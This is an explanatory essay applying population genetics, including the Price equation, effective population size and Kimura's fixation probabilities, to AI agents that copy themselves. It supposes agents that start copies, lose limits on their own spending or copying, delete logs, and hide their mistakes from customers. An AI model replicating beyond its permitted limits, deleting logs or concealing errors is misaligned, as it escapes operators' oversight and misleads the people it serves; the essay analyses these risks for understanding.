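# Population size, generation time and heritability needed for natural selection among AI agents

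## What does natural selection need besides copying and competition?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but population genetics, the mathematical study of this process, applies to anything that makes more of its own kind and passes on its traits. That could include AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks by taking actions on computers. An agent with money or access to servers can start copies of itself, which can then compete for computing power and customers. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) cites several researchers who fear that selection among AI systems would favour traits harmful to people. Whether it would, and how quickly, also depends on population size, generation time and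 heritability.

A *reproducer* is an entity that makes others of its kind, which inherit traits from it and can reproduce in turn. The reproducer and all its descendants form a *lineage*. *Fitness* is the expected number of offspring that survive to reproduce. An agent that does superb work but never starts a copy of itself has a fitness of zero, because fitness does not measure the quality of work.

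Suppose agents of one variant leave 103 surviving offspring for every 100 that the same number of competitors leave. The variant's *selection coefficient*, *s*, is its proportional advantage in fitness in one generation, which here is 0.03. The ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by 3% each generation. Chance aside, it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 311 generations.

Chance usually matters too. Fitness is the expected number of offspring, and actual numbers vary around it. If a data centre loses power or a provider closes an account, the copies running there leave no offspring, whatever their traits. Biologists call changes in the shares of variants caused by this kind of luck *drift*. Drift is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that the share of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand. (The size that matters is the *effective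 population size*, which is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. It can be far below the headcount.) Even in a large population, a new variant starts as a single individual, so luck can wipe it out at once. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) puts the chance that a beneficial mutation takes over at roughly twice its fitness advantage. A mutation that makes its carrier 3% fitter therefore has about a 6% chance of taking over, and most such mutations die out.

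In the 1970s the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for natural selection to three: members of the population must differ in their traits, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. Selection shifts the mix of traits over time when all three hold, but not when any one is missing, however harsh the competition. Yudkowsky uses stars as an example of a missing requirement. Astronomers are more likely to see long-burning stars because the others burn out sooner, which is a kind of winnowing, but later stars do not inherit that long life.

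A population can meet each of Lewontin's three conditions to only a slight degree. Agents meet all three even if their traits barely differ, their copies resemble them only faintly, and their offspring numbers are almost equal. Bacteria in a hospital full of antibiotics also meet all three. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much the traits change per generation.

### The Price equation

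The population geneticist George Price gave an exact expression for that amount in the early 1970s. Harris derives it for genotypes, and the steps for individuals are as follows.

Take *n* reproducers. Reproducer *i* has a trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ offspring, and the average number of offspring is $\bar{w}$. Its relative fitness is $w_i/\bar{w}$, so a value of 1.5 means half as many offspring again as the average. Call the average trait value among its offspring $z_i'$. In the new generation each parent counts in proportion to the offspring it left, so the new mean is

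$$\bar{z}' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\, z_i'$$

Now write $z_i'$ as the parent's own value plus whatever changed in the copying, $z_i + (z_i' - z_i)$, and subtract the old mean from both sides:

$$\bar{z}' - \bar{z} = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\, z_i - \bar{z}\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

Relative fitness averages exactly 1, which makes the expression in brackets the covariance of relative fitness with the trait. Covariance is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other, and it grows with the spread of each. The result is the Price equation:

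$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar{w}},\, z\right)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{w}{\bar{w}}\,(z' - z)\right]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next is the sum of two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring relative to the average. The second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

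The selection term depends on relative fitness, so a benefit shared equally by everyone does not affect it. Yudkowsky imagines a gene whose bearer saves the whole species from extinction. The gene would not become more common, because the rescued individuals without it reproduce just as well as those with it. Similarly, an agent that persuaded a cloud provider to double every agent's server allowance would gain no selective advantage from doing so.

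### Four agents, with good copying and bad

In a simple example, four agents sell their work and differ in one trait, the percentage of income each spends on starting copies of itself. The agents that spend more leave more offspring. In one version, copies inherit the trait perfectly. In the other, each copy keeps only half of its parent's deviation from 25%, which could happen if the underlying model defaults to spending 25% and the parent's instructions only partly override that default.

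| Agent | Spends on copies | Offspring | Relative fitness | Offspring spend (perfect) | Offspring spend (half kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 17.5% |
| B | 20% | 2 | 1.0 | 20% | 22.5% |
| C | 30% | 2 | 1.0 | 30% | 27.5% |
| D | 40% | 3 | 1.5 | 40% | 32.5% |
| Mean of the generation | 25% | 2 | 1.0 | 28.75% | 26.875% |

With perfect inheritance, the transmission term is zero, so the selection term accounts for the full 3.75-point rise in the mean. With half-kept traits, the selection term is still 3.75 because the parents and their offspring numbers are the same. The transmission term is −1.875 because D's three offspring are each 7.5 points below their parent, while A's only offspring is 7.5 points above its parent. The mean therefore rises by only 1.875 points, half as much as with perfect inheritance.

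Over several rounds, much more than half of the deviation is lost. D's deviation of 15 points shrinks to 7.5 in its offspring, 3.75 in its grandchildren, and less than one point in its great-great-grandchildren, which spend 25.9%. A's great-great-grandchildren spend 24.1%. By then, the effect of any selection among the founding four has nearly disappeared, and there is hardly any variation left for selection to act on.

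Copying errors can also be biased in one direction. If every copy spends five points less than its parent, the selection term stays at 3.75, the transmission term becomes −5, and the average falls by 1.25 points. The trait shrinks even though Lewontin's three conditions all hold and the agents that spend more on copies still out-reproduce the others. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, builds a general framework on this opposition between selection and transmission. He starts from the biologist George Williams's view that hereditary information counts as an evolutionary unit only if selection between competing units outweighs the decay from imperfect transmission, which it does not do in this example.

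The selection term can be tiny even when the correlation is close to perfect, because a covariance is the correlation multiplied by the spread of each of the two quantities. If the four agents spent 24.85%, 24.95%, 25.05% and 25.15% and left the same numbers of offspring as before, the correlation would not change, but the mean would move by 0.0375 percentage points instead of 3.75.

The equation holds for whatever offspring numbers actually occurred, including those due entirely to luck, so a nonzero selection term does not prove that selection occurred. If chance alone had assigned the numbers one, two, two and three to the four agents, the mean would have risen in half of the possible assignments, and in one out of twelve it would have risen by the full 3.75 points. With only a single generation of four agents, an observer could not tell selection from drift and would need more agents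 or more generations.

When the trait is fitness itself and inheritance is perfect, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, as Harris derives, so it never falls. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For the four agents, the variance is 0.5 and the mean is 2, so mean fitness rises by 0.25. If each trait value keeps producing the same number of offspring, D's lineage makes up about 97% of the population after ten generations. Almost nothing changes from then on, because the population can only approach the best variant present at the start, and no agent ever spends 41%.

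### Metzger's claim and Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky wrote his 2007 essay to dispute a prediction by the computer scientist Perry Metzger, whom he quotes at the start. Metzger predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, whatever technology brought, and compared wanting to be rid of it to wanting to be rid of gravity. He thought that limited resources and "multiple competing actors capable of passing on characteristics" were enough to produce selection pressure.

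Yudkowsky asked how much selection pressure there would be. He used the short form of the Price equation, which has only the selection term, and noted that it needs a correction where traits do not pass straightforwardly to offspring. The selection term is the covariance between a trait and reproductive success. Metzger's two ingredients do not make this covariance large or even guarantee that it differs from zero, since actors can compete fiercely and pass on their characteristics faithfully while those characteristics make no difference to who reproduces.

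Yudkowsky's test case is corporations, which compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off children. But much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, Yudkowsky argues, no more than about four generations' worth of selection can ever accumulate. This is the same washing-out that occurs with the four agents. DNA copies far more accurately, with around one error per hundred million bases per generation. Even if corporations copied themselves with digital fidelity, he estimates that they have had ten generations at most so far.

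Commenters on the essay disagreed. One pointed out that companies pass employees, documents, methods and software on to other companies, and that the frequencies of these things change over time, which satisfies a textbook definition of evolution. That is true, and it shows that the definition is easy to satisfy. Another observed that a firm can copy a rival's successful idea without any reproduction, which is a bigger problem for any argument based only on inheritance from parent to child.

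Yudkowsky's full list has seven requirements:

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. They vary substantially in their characteristics.
3. They vary substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The correlation between the characteristics and reproduction persists.
5. The characteristics are heritable with high fidelity over a long range of generations.
6. Births frequently replace a significant fraction of the breeding population.
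7. All of this stays true through many iterations.

Requirements 2 to 4 are the three factors of the covariance, with the added condition that the correlation last. A trait that helps its bearer this month and harms it next month does not keep spreading. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed encrypting the copying instructions of self-copying nanodevices, which Yudkowsky calls sensible. A single error would then scramble the instructions, so hardly any working variants would arise and requirement 2 would fail. Yudkowsky illustrates a failure of requirement 3 with a nanodevice that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and has a descendant whose lucky assembly error cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds. The descendant passes the error on, but the advantage is one part in a hundred million. Requirement 5 keeps the transmission term small, and requirement 6 sets the pace,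 which can drop to nearly zero once replicators have used up their resources.

*[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a summary of the essay on the forum LessWrong, adds continuing sources of new variation to the requirements. This is a fair reading of requirement 7. Selection uses up variation, as it did with the four agents, so variation can stay substantial through many iterations only if something replenishes it.

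Yudkowsky's essay opens with a plea for quantitative thinking, but its list of seven requirements names the quantities that need values and supplies few of them. "Substantial", "frequent" and "many" are no more numerical than Metzger's "limited". Yudkowsky also states the requirements as jointly sufficient for complex adaptations, yet his case against corporations treats them as necessary.

### When one step is enough

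The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the best objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He granted that the listed criteria may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that selection can have serious practical results without producing any. His example is a population of nanobots whose designers unwisely made them replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If a mutation in one nanobot leaves its offspring without a working shut-off circuit, that lineage grows exponentially while the rest of the population stops replicating.

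At Yudkowsky's copying time of 1,000 seconds, and with enough raw material, one such mutant becomes about a trillion after forty doublings, which take eleven hours. Almost none of the seven requirements matters over so short a period. The defect has to survive only forty rounds of copying instead of millions, and it does so easily because a random error is much more likely to break a circuit than to repair one. No further variation has to appear. The same thing could happen in software if an AI agent's copy lost a limit on its own spending or copying.

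Bostrom's other example needs no mutation. The economist Robin Hanson had described space colonists that burn resources wastefully to spread faster. Bostrom noted that if a few such colonists exist at the outset, selection could ensure that they come to dominate the frontier, though they might gain little in complexity.

His examples and the rise of agent D are cases of *sorting*, which is selection among existing variants without the building of any new trait. Yudkowsky's list is about *cumulative adaptation*, in which many successive selected changes build a complex trait. In his companion essay of the same year, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a part A spreads through the population over about a thousand generations, then a part B over another thousand, then a changed version of A over another thousand, and so on until, several million years later, the species has a new complex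 adaptation. Each spread of a variant from rarity to nearly the whole population is a *sweep*, and in the simplest case one sweep has to be nearly complete before the next can build on it.

Sorting requires a suitable variant, an advantage large enough for that variant to escape early loss by chance, and copying that preserves it for one sweep, the time it takes to spread through the population. Cumulative adaptation requires new useful variants after every sweep, and copying that keeps the earlier parts intact through all later sweeps. Yudkowsky gives a figure of 768 generations for the spread of a gene with a 3% advantage. At that rate, a trait whose ten parts arise and spread one after another takes 7,680 generations, plus the wait for each new part to appear. Sorting is quick only when the advantage is large, since even a single rare variant with a 3% advantage needs hundreds of generations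 to spread.

The line between the two also depends on where new variants come from. Yudkowsky argues that in a corporation, people think up the complicated changes, each of which might take a thousand bits to specify, and whether the firm went bankrupt adds only a handful of bits. Population geneticists usually assume random mutation, under which complex traits have to be built up entirely by selection. If a designer introduces heritable changes on purpose (*directed variation*, where the designer may be the parent agent itself), a finished complex trait can enter the population in one generation, and selection only has to determine whether it spreads.

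## Which AI agents count as separate reproducers?

The Price equation averages over *n* reproducers, so anyone who applies it has to decide what counts as one. This is usually obvious for animals, but an AI agent has several parts that can be passed to a copy separately, and the right count depends on which part carries the trait.

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, that developers set through training. The weights are stored in a file, and a computer starts an *instance* of the model by loading and running that file. An agent consists of an instance, its instructions, its tools and any notes it has kept from earlier work.

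Agent A is a parent of agent B if altering one of A's traits would have changed how B started out, in which case B inherits that trait from A. A is not B's parent if B would have started out exactly the same, however alike the two agents are.

### What an agent can pass on

| Unit | What the copy receives | What can differ between copies | Who starts the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Every weight, exactly | Nothing | An operator, or an agent with access to the file |
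| Fine-tuned variant | The weights after further training | The extra training, and so the weights | Usually a developer |
| Instructions and stored memories | Text, which a model then reads | Anything a user or an agent writes | An operator, or the agent itself |
| Software component | One tool, prompt or piece of code | Edits and versions | A developer, or an agent that installs it |

The weight file holds nearly all of a model's capabilities, but it is the unit least able to evolve. An agent that can use a command line and reach the file could copy it and start a new instance without help, but the copy would be exact, and natural selection requires variation. Hintze (2026) therefore concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces only by copying its file replicates but cannot evolve.

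Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights. Any later copy of the fine-tuned file inherits the change, so two differently tuned files can compete as two variants. Hintze describes a version that needs no developer, in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts that it inherited and has altered, but did not test it. (The same paper does test three other ways for a language model to reproduce, in which offspring can differ from their parent.)

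Instructions and memories are much easier for an agent to change because they are ordinary text. Suppose an agent learns that its customers pay sooner when it reminds them on a Tuesday, writes this in its notes, and starts a copy with the same notes. The copy inherits that knowledge, even if both agents rent the same model and so have identical weights. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) uses this kind of inheritance to imagine a society that gives each child an AI device with algorithms taken from the parents' devices. He writes that the devices need only that transfer to reproduce.

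A software component can multiply even among agents that never reproduce, as when one agent shares a useful tool with a hundred others. One biological parallel is transmissible cancer, in which tumour cells pass from one animal to another. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses cases in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. These tumours began as part of an animal's body and became separate lineages, which mutate and undergo selection over many generations. A component that led its host agent to install it in other agents could spread in the same way, even if it made all of them worse at their work.

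The online essay *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* takes the component view much further. It considers a hypothetical AI that sustains itself without people and so must manufacture replacements for its worn-out hardware. Each part stores some code, which in the essay's definition includes the physical layout of the circuits. Some variants of this code will be better than others at getting the hardware around them rebuilt. On this view, even a single AI is a population. The essay argues that anyone who denies that such an AI would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has a fitness advantage above zero.

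That last step leaves out chance, which outweighs very small advantages. The essay also describes hardware parts as rigidly dependent on one another. Parts that always fail and get replaced together leave equal numbers of successors, so the selection term among them is zero. Still, the essay is right that a trait can spread at a level below the agent, in which case agents are the wrong units to count.

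A reproducer can also be larger than a single agent. Yudkowsky argues that corporations hardly evolve because a spin-off cannot inherit its parent's key officers. Rainey's 2026 paper suggests that a firm could get around this by keeping its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new people and produce a descendant firm that resembled the old one. The reproducer would be the firm and its AI together, so ten thousand agents working inside the firm would count as one reproducer.

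### Copies that an operator starts

Suppose an operator starts 1,000 instances from a master file on Monday and another 1,000 on Tuesday. All 2,000 are siblings, because they all come from the file. Tuesday's instances are not the offspring of Monday's, since they would have started out the same however well or badly Monday's had performed. If Monday's results lead the operator to start 5,000 instances on Tuesday instead, more copies of the file have been made, but no instance has out-reproduced another.

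If, on Monday night, the operator instead picks the ten highest-earning agents and loads their notes into Tuesday's agents, each new agent has a parent, even though no agent started any copying.

An experiment in Rainey's 2023 paper shows that selection can work on entities that cannot reproduce without outside help. Researchers filled 60 small wells with an equal mix of two bacterial strains, one glowing red and the other green, which together looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and reproduced each one by moving two samples of about 100 cells into fresh wells. The mixture survived when they chose the yellowest communities, but when they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds.

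Hintze, by contrast, does not count a bus timetable as alive, because it cannot copy itself, although engineers often improve timetables with genetic algorithms, programs that copy and vary the better candidates. That is a reasonable view of what life is, but the equations of population genetics apply whenever new entities take their traits from particular earlier ones, even if those entities cannot copy themselves.

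Who starts the copying affects which traits spread. An operator who chooses which agents to copy acts as a breeder, so the agents that multiply are the ones the operator prefers, and the operator can stop the copying at any time. Among agents that start their own copying, a tendency to do so spreads whether or not anyone wants it to.

Some copies that agents start do not count as separate reproducers either. An agent might write instructions for fifty helpers and launch them for one job, with each helper stopping when its part is done. The helpers inherit traits but leave no offspring. Worker bees are much the same, and Rainey treats the whole honeybee colony as an individual because new colonies derive from a single queen. By the same logic, the agent and its helpers are one reproducer, even though a dashboard would list 51 agents.

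### A million instances can be one variant

Instances of an unmodified model can behave differently because language models usually generate each word partly at random and different instances receive different tasks. One instance may be cautious and another reckless. If the reckless one gets more work as a result, that is not natural selection, because the next instance starts from the same file, which neither of them has changed.

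In the earlier example, agents A to D had a selection term of 3.75 points. If all four ran on one unmodified model that by default spends 25% of its income on copies, and differed only by chance, every copy would start again at 25%. D's three offspring would be 15 points below their parent, and A's single offspring would be 15 points above its parent. The transmission term would then be −3.75 points, which exactly cancels the selection term. The two terms would also cancel with a million agents, or after a thousand generations.

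A population of exact file copies stays a clone until someone, perhaps an agent, edits or retrains one of the files. A colony of bacteria also starts as a clone, but DNA copying errors soon produce variants.

Developers replace their models with better ones, a pattern that Rainey's 2026 paper calls "persistence without descent". A company retrains and updates its model, each version keeps the previous one's improvements, and changes accumulate although nothing has reproduced. Rainey compares this process to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, as if a blacksmith's children were born with strong arms. Users may run millions of instances of a model without adding a competitor to this line of versions.

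These distinctions affect how to interpret published counts of agents. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the same figure. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and all those run by its customers.

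Neither report gives the number of model versions behind the 30,000 agents or indicates whether any agent passed its notes to another. If the inheriting unit is the weight file, there were only as many variants as different weight files in use, possibly only one. If the unit is a set of notes, the number could range from zero, if all notes disappear when a task ends, to 30,000, if every agent keeps its own and passes them on. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A population geneticist would also want a list of distinct variants and a record of which agent descended from which.

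### From head count to effective population size

Even when every agent is a true reproducer, the effective population size is usually smaller than the head count. The measure is based on an idealised population of *N* parents, in which each generation consists of *N* offspring, each copied from a parent drawn at random. The same parent can be drawn several times, and about 37% of parents leave no offspring by chance alone.

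In this idealised population, two members of the new generation share a parent with probability 1/*N*. If the probability is higher in the real population, fewer parents supplied the new generation and drift is stronger. The effective size, $N_e$, is the value of *N* at which the idealised population has the same probability as the real one, so it equals one divided by the real population's probability.

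That chance follows from the offspring numbers. Let parent *i* leave $k_i$ offspring, and keep the population constant at *N*, so that the mean number of offspring is one. There are $N(N-1)$ ways to pick one member of the new generation and then a different one. In $k_i(k_i-1)$ of these, both are offspring of parent *i*. The chance of a shared parent is therefore

$$P = \frac{\sum_i k_i(k_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

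Call the variance in offspring number *V*. Because the mean is one, *V* is the average of $k_i^2$ minus one, so $\sum_i k_i^2 = N(V+1)$. Subtracting $\sum_i k_i = N$ leaves $NV$ for the top of the fraction, and so

$$P = \frac{V}{N-1}, \qquad N_e = \frac{1}{P} = \frac{N-1}{V} \approx \frac{N}{V}$$

Of Rainey's bacterial communities in 60 wells, thirty left two offspring each and thirty left none. The variance in offspring number is therefore exactly one, and the effective population size, $N_e$, is 59. Discarding half the population in every round causes no more drift than occurs in the idealised population.

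Software allows much more unequal numbers of offspring. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents and refills all 10,000 places each generation from only ten parents, with 1,000 offspring each. The average of $k_i^2$ is 1,000, the variance is 999, and $N_e$ is about 10. If one of the ten fills half the places and the other nine split the rest evenly, $N_e$ drops to 3.6. If a single parent fills every place, $N_e$ is 1. Few animals could come near such a variance, because their offspring take time and food to produce, whereas an agent can fill 10,000 places as fast as the machines can load its files.

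Limits on who may reproduce have the same effect. If only 200 of the 10,000 agents are allowed to start new copies, and the parent of each new copy is chosen at random from those 200, then $N_e$ is 200.

The formula gives the same result whether the parents were chosen by chance or for their performance. If an operator picks ten parents strictly on earnings, the choice is still random with respect to any trait unrelated to earnings, such as a habit of deleting logs. If four of the ten happen to delete logs, then 40% of the next generation will too, even if the habit was rare before.

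Effective population size can also exceed the number of agents. If an operator moves a fleet to new servers and replaces each agent with exactly one copy of itself, no two copies share a parent and the variance in offspring number is zero, so there is neither drift nor selection.

### Why one crash outweighs many good generations

Population sizes change, and the small generations count for more than the large ones. To see why, take the chance that two randomly chosen agents carry different variants, and call it *H*. Two agents that share a parent carry the same variant, provided copying is exact. If no new variants arise, *H* therefore shrinks in each generation by the factor $1 - 1/N_t$, where $N_t$ is that generation's effective size. After *T* generations,

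$$H_T = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{N_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{N_2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{1}{N_T}\right)$$

A population of constant size $N_e$ would have lost the same amount if $(1-1/N_e)^T$ equalled this product. When the sizes are not too small, the losses simply add up, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N_e} \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N_T}\right)$$

This is the harmonic mean. Suppose a population spends 29 generations at 1,000 agents and one generation at 10. The 29 large generations contribute 0.029 to the sum of reciprocals and the small one contributes 0.1, so the small one accounts for more than three quarters of the drift. Thirty divided by 0.129 is about 233, although the ordinary average of the sizes is 967. The exact product gives 224, because the approximation is less accurate for a population as small as 10.

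A crash of this kind can happen without changing the number of running agents. For example, suppose a fleet always has 10,000 agents and reproduces as the idealised population does, except that once every 30 generations the operator refills all the places from ten saved agents. The harmonic mean is then about 292.

### Agents that share a fate

The formula $N/V$ assumes that each agent's luck is independent of its relatives' luck. This assumption often fails for software, because related agents tend to depend on the same things.

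Agents that share a machine may not count as separate reproducers, because they can be lost or copied together. Suppose 10,000 agents run on 100 machines, and each agent starts its copies on its own machine, so that in time every machine holds a single family of 100. Machines fail at random, and the operator restores each failed machine from a complete image of a surviving one. An agent on a failed machine leaves no offspring and an agent on a copied machine leaves two, so the variance in offspring number, $V$, may be close to one and $N/V$ close to 10,000. But because whole families are lost or copied together, the variants drift as they would in a population of about 100. If the copies had been placed on machines at random, each failure would have removed about 1% of every family, and the effective size would have stayed near 10,000.

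Agents that share credentials can all stop together, even when they run on different continents. An agent that starts a copy may have to give it a login, a payment account or a key to a model provider's service, most obviously its own. The copy then passes the same key to its own copies. If the provider cancels the key, all the related agents that hold it stop. Five thousand agents on 20 accounts may therefore drift more like 20 reproducers than like 5,000. Some of these losses are selection rather than chance, since a provider may close an account because its agents send spam. If the tendency to send spam is heritable, accounts without it will outlast accounts with it.

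Updates can remove all variation in some traits. When a provider replaces the model beneath a whole fleet, the new weight file becomes the only parent of every agent the fleet runs afterwards. For traits in the weights, $N_e$ in that generation is one and *H* is multiplied by zero, which large generations before or after cannot make up for. The update may leave the agents' notes unchanged and so cause no drift in traits stored there, though the new model may respond to the notes differently. A fleet can therefore have one effective size for traits in the weights and another for traits in the notes. Agents that run on their own copy of a model's weights, outside the provider's control, do not receive the update and keep their differences.

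An operator can also stop every agent at once. Mint reports that on Anthropic's platform, all the agents' actions pass through an online monitor before they take effect, and that in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such a monitor is meant to catch dangerous behaviour, but if it went down and the system allowed no unchecked actions, all 30,000 agents would stop together. The effect on drift would depend on how the operator restarted them. If every agent resumed from its own saved state, each would have exactly one successor and there would be no drift. If the operator instead started 30,000 agents from one saved state, the head count would recover completely, but the effective size for that generation would be one.

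## How many reproducers does selection need to outweigh chance?

The larger a trait's advantage, the fewer reproducers selection needs. A trait that doubles an agent's offspring can easily take over a fleet of ten, but one that adds a tenth of a percent needs thousands of reproducers for its advantage to outweigh chance.

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived how the probability that a variant eventually takes over the whole population (*fixation*) depends on population size and the variant's advantage. Most of his examples concern organisms with two copies of every gene, but his general result also covers asexual organisms with a single copy, which are a closer match for an agent that copies itself. The formulas below are for the single-copy case and assume an idealised population, whose effective size $N_e$ equals its head count $N$.

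Let $u(p)$ be the probability of takeover for a variant whose share of the population is now $p$. Over one generation the share changes by a small amount. Selection makes the average change $s\,p(1-p)$, and drift gives the change a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. The variant's prospects today must equal the average of its prospects over all the shares it might have tomorrow. Writing out that average to second order gives

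$$s\,p(1-p)\,u'(p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2N}\,u''(p) = 0$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, which leaves $u'' = -2Ns\,u'$. The slope of $u$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2Nsp}$. Since $u$ is zero for an absent variant and one for a universal variant,

$$u(p) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

A new variant starts as a single individual, so its share is $1/N$ and its probability of takeover is

$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

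For small $s$, the numerator is close to $2s$, the variant's chance in an unlimited population, where the only danger is dying out while it is still rare. The denominator corrects for population size and is almost exactly one when $Ns$ is large. When $Ns$ is small, the denominator is close to $2Ns$, so the whole fraction is close to $1/N$, the chance for a variant with no advantage. That chance is $1/N$ because one of today's $N$ individuals will eventually be the ancestor of the entire population, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

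| Reproducers | Takeover with a 1% advantage | Takeover by chance alone | Takeover with a 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

The probability in the second column falls as the population grows, but much more slowly than the probability of takeover by chance alone. With ten reproducers, a 1% advantage or disadvantage barely changes the variant's prospects. With 10,000, a 1% advantage makes takeover about 200 times as likely as it would be by chance alone, and a 1% disadvantage rules it out.

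### How large is large enough?

For small advantages, the improvement over chance depends only on the product $Ns$. The variant is 1.1 times as likely to take over as a neutral one when $Ns$ is 0.1, 2.3 times as likely at 1, and 20 times as likely at 10. Real populations usually have an effective size $N_e$ below the head count, so the relevant product is $N_e s$. Biologists often put the boundary between chance and selection at $s = 1/N_e$. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, for example, treats harmful mutations with smaller effects as neutral. Chance still strongly affects the outcome at this boundary, so selection dominates only when $N_e s$ is well above one.

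| Advantage | $N_e$ at the boundary ($N_e s = 1$) | $N_e$ for selection to dominate ($N_e s = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Many dispositions people worry about in AI agents may have little effect on copying. Suppose agents that admit their mistakes lose a few customers and leave 0.01% fewer offspring than agents that hide them. For selection against candour to outweigh chance, the effective population would have to be well above 10,000. The previous section's fleet of 10,000 agents, periodically refilled from ten saved agents, had an effective size of about 292. $N_e s$ would then be 0.03, and chance would decide whether candour survived. Several such fleets could start with the same mix of agents and end up with opposite habits. An operator also could not count on selection to preserve a good habit that helps agents reproduce only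 very slightly.

Even a large population does not ensure that selection outweighs chance if the advantage keeps changing. Kimura considered a variant held by 1% of a very large population, with an advantage that varies randomly each generation. When the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, the variant takes over only about 3% of the time. This would be the case, for example, if the advantage averaged 1% but typically swung 32 percentage points either way. If the 1% advantage were constant, the variant would be practically certain to take over.

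### One copy or a thousand

The same advantage gives a common variant a much better chance of taking over than a new one. For a variant that already makes up half the population, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-Ns})$. With a 1% advantage, its chance of taking over is 52% among ten reproducers, 73% among 100 and 99.995% among 1,000. A single new copy with the same advantage has only about a 2% chance, whether there are 1,000 reproducers or a million.

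A new variant is less likely to be lost by chance as it gains copies. *Investigating the Consequences of Interference between Multiple CD8+ T Cell Escape Mutations*, a study of early HIV infection, assumes that a variant is safe from chance loss once it has $1/s$ copies, or 100 copies for a 1% advantage. That threshold is slightly too low. By Kimura's formula, a variant with this advantage and 100 copies in a large population takes over about 86% of the time, and it needs about 230 copies for a 99% chance. An operator who launches a new kind of agent as 500 copies therefore skips the stage when most useful mutants die out.

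Simulations agree with the figure of $2s$ when the advantage is small. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports a test that placed one favoured variant in a virtual population of 250,000 and followed it until it took over or died out, with 200,000 repeats for each value of the advantage. The results matched $2s$ for small advantages and fell below it for large ones. The formula has to fail for large advantages because it can give a probability above one, as it does for an advantage of 60%.

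The exact multiple also depends on how unequally agents reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the survival probability as $2s$ divided by the variance in offspring number, which is about one in the idealised population. If every agent splits into two and half of the copies are then removed at random, the variance is one half and the survival probability is $4s$, the same value that *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* uses for dividing bacteria. If a few agents produce most of the next generation by chance and the variance is 10, a newcomer with a 5% advantage has a 1% chance of survival instead of roughly 10%.

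A mutant can also improve its odds by enlarging the whole population. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* finds that when a mutant does this as soon as it appears, a large enough increase almost removes the risk of losing it in the first generation. An agent that won more servers for all agents would gain no selective advantage, but it would leave more copies, so chance would be less likely to eliminate them all.

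### Waiting for a useful mutant

If the population has no useful variant yet, it has to wait for one. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a new copy carries a particular useful change. A population of $N$ then produces $N\mu$ such mutants per generation, of which a fraction $u$ eventually take over. As McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, explain, the average wait is one divided by the rate of successes. In a large population $u$ is about $2s$, so the wait in generations is

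$$T \approx \frac{1}{N\mu \times 2s}$$

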